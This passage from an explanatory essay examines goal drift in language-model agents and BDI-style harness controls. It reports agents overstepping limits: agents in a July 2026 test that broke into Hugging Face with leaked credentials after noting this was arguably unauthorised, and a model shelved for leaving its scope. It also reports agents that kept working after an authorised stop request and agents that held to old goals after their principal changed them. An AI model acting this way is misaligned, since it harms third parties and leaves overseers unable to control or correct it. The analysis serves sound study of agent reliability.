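Arike and colleagues changed the transcripts to find out why this is hard. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, which kept the context the same length but removed the examples to copy. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini also drifted less when it took over a transcript that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun.

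An agent that copies its earlier behaviour can look committed, but it continues a mistaken course of action as readily as a sound one. It lacks the conditions for giving up that a BDI commitment strategy includes.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a more explicit prompt and a score that returns to zero if the agent corrects itself. When all the money is invested, this score is the share held in the wrong stocks. Under similar pressure, every newer model kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

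The newer models did less well when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Several continued its mistake, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned consistently to the assigned goal. Some others identified the right goal in their reasoning but did not pursue it effectively. In a similar test with a temporary goal, models bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones already held. These results matter for services in which a stronger model takes over work that a cheaper one began.

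Menon and colleagues also changed the agent's goal after 15 quarters, from maximising profit to keeping emissions low. They edited the system prompt without drawing the agent's attention to the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, though the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. An agent that keeps to the old goal fails a principal who has changed their mind, as the single-minded BDI assistant did when it bought a ticket for a cancelled meeting.

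The models ranked differently under directly conflicting instructions. When the system prompt called for profit and the next user message called for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Whether following the user is an error depends on who the principal is. If the user is the principal and the developer only supplied a default, the user's instruction may deserve priority.

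In a second simulation, the agent managed an emergency room queue with the goal of putting insured patients first. Administrators' messages and the deaths of critically ill patients who waited created pressure to drift from that goal. An agent that resists this pressure scores well for goal adherence, but few people would want it in a hospital. The experiment also showed that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting, so results from the trading simulation may not apply to booking travel.

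The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025. Arike and colleagues warned that their simulation was too simple to compare future models, because the best agent in 2025 hardly drifted. A low drift score over 30 short trading quarters is therefore weak evidence about 2026 agents that work for hours or days. A test for drift would also miss the failure of the *ShutdownMod* agents that carried on after an authorised request to stop, because they kept to their task too firmly.

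### Adding a BDI structure

Since the model itself does not enforce commitment, a designer can make the harness do so. Nowaczyk proposes treating the agent's memory as its beliefs, its goals and constraints as its desires, and its active plans and tool calls as its intentions. The model can suggest any of these, but separate code decides what the agent adopts. His proposal has three main controls:

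- An *adoption filter* decides whether a suggested goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval.
- An *execution monitor* checks whether the situation still supports the intention while the agent carries it out.
- A *reconsideration policy* specifies which signals make the agent plan again, and how often it may do so.

In the travel example, the model might suggest the train. The adoption filter would show the principal the £60 fare and wait for approval, and the execution monitor would check for a cancellation. The reconsideration policy could use the earlier £78 threshold, which assumes that comparing the options again costs £8. If the fare rose to £75, the harness would not prompt the model to reconsider, so the agent would keep to the train as predictably as a BDI program would.

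Nowaczyk's main example is an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a fleet of vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model proposes an explanation and a response. Other components check the proposal against known faults and run a simulation. They allow the agent to reduce the vehicle's power only if the predicted risk is high enough. If a check fails, the agent takes no action and alerts a person.

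Such checks are much easier to test or formally verify than the model is. A few lines of code that reject any payment over £100 work the same way whatever text the model produces. But the code checks only payments made through the payment tool, and an agent that also has a web browser and the principal's card details can pay on a website instead. The designer therefore has to limit the agent's other tools too, which removes some of the flexibility that makes a language model useful.

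The opposite approach starts with a BDI program and uses language models for some of its parts. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two examples. ChatBDI combines a language model with a BDI framework based on Jason. NatBDI keeps the BDI reasoning cycle but lets people write beliefs and plans in ordinary language. It selects plans using a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

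An ordinary AgentSpeak program cannot use the belief "trains to Manchester leave every hour" to satisfy the condition `railway(manchester)` unless a programmer connects the two. With NatBDI's approach, a language model could infer the condition from the belief. But the model may be wrong, so the agent could select a plan whose condition is false even though all its beliefs are true. A proof that the agent uses a plan only when its beliefs support it would then depend on the model's accuracy.

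Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, give language models a formal vocabulary for mental states. A program can use it to record which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention serves and when each was held. The researchers test whether this vocabulary helps a model detect contradictions and describe mental states coherently. An agent could use such a record to explain its actions, but a coherent description of its mental states does not show that it will act on them.

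Agiollo and Omicini include many language-model agents in their survey even when the developers never mention BDI. They reason that an agent's written account of its surroundings corresponds easily to a set of beliefs. This is useful for comparing designs, but it also means that an agent can count as BDI-like without any rule that makes it keep its intentions. They also ask how many of the proposed systems come with software that runs.

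The advantages of these structures are mostly expected rather than measured. Nowaczyk argues from design principles and worked examples, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* says NatBDI could reduce the need for retraining when plans change. Measuring the gain would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the BDI layer, then counting completed tasks, broken limits and requests for human help. Simpler changes have measured effects. A more explicit prompt reduced drift in Arike and colleagues' experiments, and reasoning before answering made the GPT-5.4 models' choices more consistent.

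### The July 2026 incident and the word "intends"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) reports that the agents had built a kind of message board, and that their exchanges looked eerily like people talking. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a "civilization". Rao's *walter mitty effects in ai incident* (2026) places this view at one extreme of the debate. At the other extreme are sceptics who regard the episode as an ordinary security failure involving exposed credentials, excessive privileges and a badly isolated test.

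Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that Patel's description distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI. She argues that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience, and that the real danger is inadequate safeguards. Her worry about who gets the blame is reasonable, but a word that misleads people about sentience can still help them predict behaviour, so the two effects need to be judged separately.

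Arike and colleagues take the second question from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *intentional stance* treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals because this can produce useful predictions, whatever is happening inside the system. Arike and colleagues' results give this approach some support, because the agents' stated goals were informative, at least in their simulation. When asked for its goal at the end of each run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated one that conflicted with the goal it had been given, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. These answers closely matched how the agents had invested.

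METR judged in its August 2026 report that the agents in the July incident mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them. Researchers can check this using the idea behind Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, which is to consider whether an agent would still have reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed. If METR is right, agents given a full explanation of the scoring at the start should attack much less often, whereas the explanation should make little difference if they mainly wanted the answers.

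The sceptics' account also implies that removing the exposed credentials and isolating the test properly would have prevented this attack. That is probably true whatever the agents were aiming at, and it is the more urgent repair. But it is little help in predicting what the same agents would do if they found a different weakness. A claim about their aims is useful for that, and it is compatible with the sceptics' account.

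*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* (2026) discusses an agent's written reasoning, taken from OpenAI's account of the incident. The agent was considering whether to use leaked credentials and noted that this was potentially outside the scope of its task, arguably unauthorised and risky. It also noted that the attack could help achieve the goal, and it went ahead. Independent investigators found that this was not an isolated case. If the written reasoning reflects how the agent chose, reminding it of the scope of its task would probably not have been enough, because it had already considered the scope.

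However, a model's written account of its motives may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so Arike and colleagues measured trades. The records of the July incident include more than 70,000 messages and files, so a reader can find striking passages to support almost any interpretation. Experiments that change one condition and repeat the task are more reliable evidence than quotations.

Even a correct description of an agent's usual aim may be too coarse for safety. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Suppose an agent respects its limits in 99% of runs. The description "it intends to stay within its limits" then predicts any single run very well, but the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is 63%. A company that runs the agent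 thousands of times needs to know the failure rate and to have a barrier outside the model.

Another issue is where an agent's purposes come from. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that people impose them from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He argues that this applies even to AI systems that begin to pursue goals their developers did not want. He also thinks AI could develop purposes of its own, and that recognising this gives people the chance to keep building it as a tool instead.

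Shea's distinction matters for the moral standing of AI systems, but it does little to help a principal predict what an agent will do next. A goal that came from outside can still lead an agent to break into another company's computers. The distinction also doesn't separate the three designs, because BDI programs and utility-based agents get their goals from people too.

Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that engineers who want to build AI agents must give them ways to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified, through either design or training. A BDI interpreter does part of this by recording intentions, and a utility-based agent does it by judging every option with the same function. In a language-model agent, it depends on training and the harness. Describing such agents in terms of beliefs and goals can therefore predict one agent's behaviour well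 and another's badly. When Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt, for example, some models pursued the new goal while others kept working towards the old one.
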